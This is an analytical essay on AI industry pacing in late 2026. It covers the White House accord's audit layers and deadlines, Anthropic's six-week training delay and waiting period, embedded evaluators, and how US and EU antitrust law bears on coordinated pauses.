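On September 12, Amodei published the essay calling for the industry to pace itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

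The endorsements may have raised each leader's confidence that the others would join a slowdown, which helps in a stag hunt. But none of the four specified a speed, so none had promised anything an inspector could check.

In the essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared both companies to slow down without the government or be suspected of seeking rules that would protect them from competition.

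Altman and Musk might have been following Amodei's example, or all three might have been responding to the same pressure. The endorsements came after months of security incidents, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and growing demands in Congress for action.

### What the White House accord requires

The agreement that emerged on September 29 was about safety controls. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

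- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

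The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

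A company could comply fully with the accord and still develop AI as fast as it can. An audit might slow it down indirectly, if the auditor found a problem that took months to fix. But nothing in the four layers limits how much computing power a company uses, how often it trains a new model or how much research it hands over to AI. In Gan's model, described earlier, labs respond to safety audits by speeding up.

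The third layer also shares a weakness with Responsible Care. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could pass. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the reports go to its own directors. The audits still have some value, because an auditor could find that a control had failed, which the company may not have known or wanted to know.

In October, the administration set up a task force to carry out the accord. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

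| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

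The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards those auditors will apply are due, and the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The wording is weakest on the board. Companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

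Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no stated penalty for missing a date. A company that missed one might annoy an administration that buys its products and controls its exports, which could hurt the company. But any harm would depend more on the administration's mood than on the accord, and the administration has been reluctant to slow the companies down.

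### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

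This is the closest any frontier AI company is known to have come to a unilateral pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

The delay looks smaller when compared with the pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that doubled its pace but stopped all development for six weeks would still make about 77% more progress that year than the year before. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, which is much less than a complete stop.

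Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Martin had expected the market's reaction to be a strong incentive not to slow down. One day's trading is poor evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. The shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, as Parekh (2026) mentions in *AI*, so they may have been recovering. Investors might also have thought that a six-week delay would do the company little harm, and they have not yet had to judge a delay that let a rival take the lead.

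Outsiders also had no way to confirm that Anthropic had given anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The same doubt applies to OpenAI in April 2023. Another commenter thought a secret training run would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. A third didn't expect Amodei to throw away Anthropic's reputation for a minor gain, except perhaps when superintelligence was only months away, which is the problem of the known last day again.

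Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, investors might have been able to sue under securities law if Amodei had knowingly lied about the delay. But that law doesn't punish a company for changing its plans, so Anthropic could lawfully have started the training run in December if it had disclosed that it was doing so.

The company also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Waiting limits the speed of AI development because AI companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones.

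A waiting period may not slow AI progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing could add "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model.

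The difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company that wants its rivals bound too. But a company would want that in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so the difference isn't evidence of which game it is in.

### From blocking releases to blocking training

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to put into law. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing by government agencies or organizations they license, embedded evaluators, and pacing of frontier development. The last would let the government block both the training and the deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. In June, Anthropic had asked only that the government be able to block deployment. The change is significant because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing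 it.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that promise depends on what the company believes, so no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

Until there is a law, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this works as he describes, a company that refused to slow down would lose researchers as a result.

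Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the strategy. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and pushing others to do both. He also suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The evidence so far is one chief executive's account of recruiting. Even if it is accurate, rivals will more readily copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety method, than give up months of progress.

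### Evaluators with badges

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is probably the most useful step so far for a future limit on the speed of AI development. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

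These evaluators check safety practices, and neither company has asked them to enforce a pace. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at the company's invitation, and found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed. This suggests that an outsider with enough access can estimate how fast a laboratory is moving, as a pacing agreement would require. However, the estimate covered only well-specified tasks and compared one year with another. An inspector who had to detect cheating within weeks would need a much faster measure.

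Evaluators with badges and laptops might also notice a secret training run that used thousands of chips, which would make pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if the company's rivals have evaluators too. The accord calls for all six signatories to have an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how much that person must be allowed to see. If a company let its auditor read reports but not monitor its computers, rivals would learn little about how fast the company was moving.

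### A record without a hard case

No group of AI companies has yet agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, so none has had the chance to break such an agreement. Some companies did not join a pause, some loosened their own promises, and some slowed down on their own terms. But no company has had to decide whether to keep an agreement that required sacrifice after seeing its rivals keep it. This is the largest gap in the record, because that choice separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

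Few companies have clearly broken a promise to stop, but a company that finds its policy too demanding can revise it, as Anthropic did, and then comply with the new version. Counting only breaches would therefore make the companies look more reliable than they are. Still, it would be unfair to treat every revision as a breach, because some early promises were guesses about technology that did not yet exist.

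The companies that slowed down also chose when to do it and how much to give up. Anthropic's six weeks are good evidence that a leading laboratory will sometimes make a modest sacrifice for safety without a law, but not of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it or the delay had to last two years. The accord's first deadline, on December 31, won't test this either, because it only requires six of the world's richest companies to hire an auditor within four weeks.

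## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Anthropic was free to delay its own training run by six weeks, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait might have broken US antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. For the same reason, cigarette companies asked in 1969 for protection from antitrust law so that they could stop advertising on television and radio together.

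A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify each other of dangerous results, let someone check their compliance, and penalize any company that cheats. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that these same features would help prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were.

### When an agreement is illegal in itself

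Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means courts will not consider their benefits. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. A coordinated pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, because the companies would promise not to develop products they could have sold.

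In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits on how many college football games could be televised. It said that courts ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason in this case because colleges cannot offer football unless they agree on some rules, such as the size of the field. It struck down the limits even under that test. AI companies might claim a similar exception by arguing that safe AI is impossible without some agreement among them. The comparison is not very close, since an AI company, unlike a football team, can offer its product without its rivals' cooperation.

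*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle. An engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their industry. AI companies defending a pause would be making nearly the same argument.

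Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to engineers, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But this is only a difference of degree, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out a five-step scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

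1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

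Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It can test the model, stop work and investigate without any antitrust problem, because it is acting alone. The antitrust problem starts when its rivals hold back their own models because of its result. Deciding together when to resume could also be a problem, because the companies would in effect be agreeing on release dates.

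Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead compares their legal risks.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's separate contract with the same auditor | In between |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

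Voluntary pausing is fairly safe because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and companies that merely behave alike have not necessarily made one. But one company's promise can later become an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help, and the two would then have an agreement that might restrict output.

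A formal contract is the riskiest form of agreement to slow down. It might not even help companies hold each other to the agreement, because a court would probably refuse to enforce the penalties in an illegal contract.

The mutual auditor described earlier keeps the companies legally separate, since they sign nothing with one another. Felstead considers this version easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and courts can infer a conspiracy from separate contracts with a shared partner. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

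A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. The White House accord is not such a law, so President Trump's signature would probably not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI.

Antitrust law therefore lets a company pause alone and receive S, but makes it risky for several companies to agree to a pause that would give each of them R.

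### A lawsuit built on public statements

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint contains no internal documents and relies on press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance.

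Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

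The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say that subscribers get less for their money if rivals improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

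The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak, because none of the four leaders named a speed. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. A pause with a defined limit and a shared auditor would have given the plaintiffs much better evidence.

The plaintiffs want treble damages, or three times what they lost. Suppose a court found that a year-long pause had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to 10 million people. Their losses would total $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. State attorneys general can sue too, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

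The prospect of such a lawsuit mainly affects whether firms agree to pause. With the basic payoffs, a pause raises each firm's payoff from 1 to 3, so the firms should not agree to one if they expect legal liability to cost each of them more than 2. A firm that signs and then cheats is still liable for the agreement, so the liability does not make cheating more attractive.

### Waiting for guidance

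In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on how they judged collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines at the end of 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026, the FTC announced that the agencies were seeking public comments on possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

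The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued new ones by early December. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, but many thought guidance would help. One doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the *Professional Engineers* case.

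Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. According to ProMarket, the department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. But those suppliers wanted to speed up production, whereas AI companies would be asking to slow development. A letter also does not rule out later enforcement or prevent customers from suing.

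Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of sharing test results or accident reports, but a pause is harder to fit into existing law. For instance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from per se illegality and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead's longer paper suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a demonstrated risk.

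### Europe's different test

European Union law is no more lenient towards pauses. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Unlike in a US per se case, companies can in principle justify any such agreement, but they must show that it brings progress or other economic benefits, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. A pause would meet these conditions only if regulators counted an avoided disaster as a benefit to consumers.

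In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The carmakers had the technology to do better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on it. The case shows that agreeing not to improve a product can be illegal even without price fixing, although an AI pause would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one. The EU's antitrust chief seems to regard AI competition as a safeguard, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

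### Safety as an excuse

A sincere pause in AI development could look the same to outsiders as a cartel. If the leading AI companies wanted to form a cartel, they would agree to stop spending billions on better models, keep charging customers for the old ones, and ask for regulations that newcomers could not afford to follow. They would say the agreement was for safety, and few outsiders would know enough about their models to contradict them. The companies might even believe it, since people are quick to believe in dangers that justify what they already want to do.

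FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson came close to this argument in September. Giving his personal opinion, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the remaining companies stop competing with each other. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go considerably further than the waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

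*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that the companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and that their models should not need government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He is right that each company can legally slow down alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down while the others continue gets the worst payoff. Liability also has the same limit as a fine, because a company can't pay more than it has.

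Karpf has a nearly opposite complaint. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and rely too much on the industry to regulate itself. Karpf expects evaluators inside AI companies to be either outmatched or tempted by jobs there, since the companies pay so well. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose huge fines.

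Sacks therefore objects mainly to new government controls, while Karpf objects mainly to letting companies shape and police their own. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposes a way to organize safety talks.

Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends partly on what it limits. A cap on how capable any model may be lets a company six months behind catch up while the leaders wait, whereas a pause that stops every company where it is preserves their lead. Faking a pause would cost AI companies a lot of revenue. Suspicion that a pause protects the leaders is most reasonable when the proposal freezes the ranking of companies or makes it harder for new ones to enter.

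### Making the excuse harder to use

A narrow agreement would give companies less cover for collusion. It could limit only the most dangerous training or research, and leave the companies to compete on price, reliability and service. They would not need to discuss customers or prices. Publishing the rules would let customers and smaller rivals check that the agreement stayed within these limits. An independent evaluator could decide when a pause starts and ends, so that the companies could not declare an emergency whenever a challenger was catching up. These safeguards would help the agreement under the rule of reason, but would not guarantee a court's approval.

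An expiry date would stop a temporary pause from becoming a permanent cartel, but it could weaken the pause, because firms that all know the last day may stop complying before it arrives. One solution is for an outside body to decide every six months whether to renew the pause. Under grim trigger with the basic payoffs, firms that value the next six months at 95% of the present six would keep the pause if they saw at least a 53% chance of renewal each time.

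Government rules would solve the antitrust problem and bind American companies that refused to join an agreement. They would not prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, because companies can lawfully lobby for rules that hurt their rivals. But those rivals could lobby too, and could publicly object to a bill before it became law. In June, Felstead considered a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's legislative proposals have since met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).
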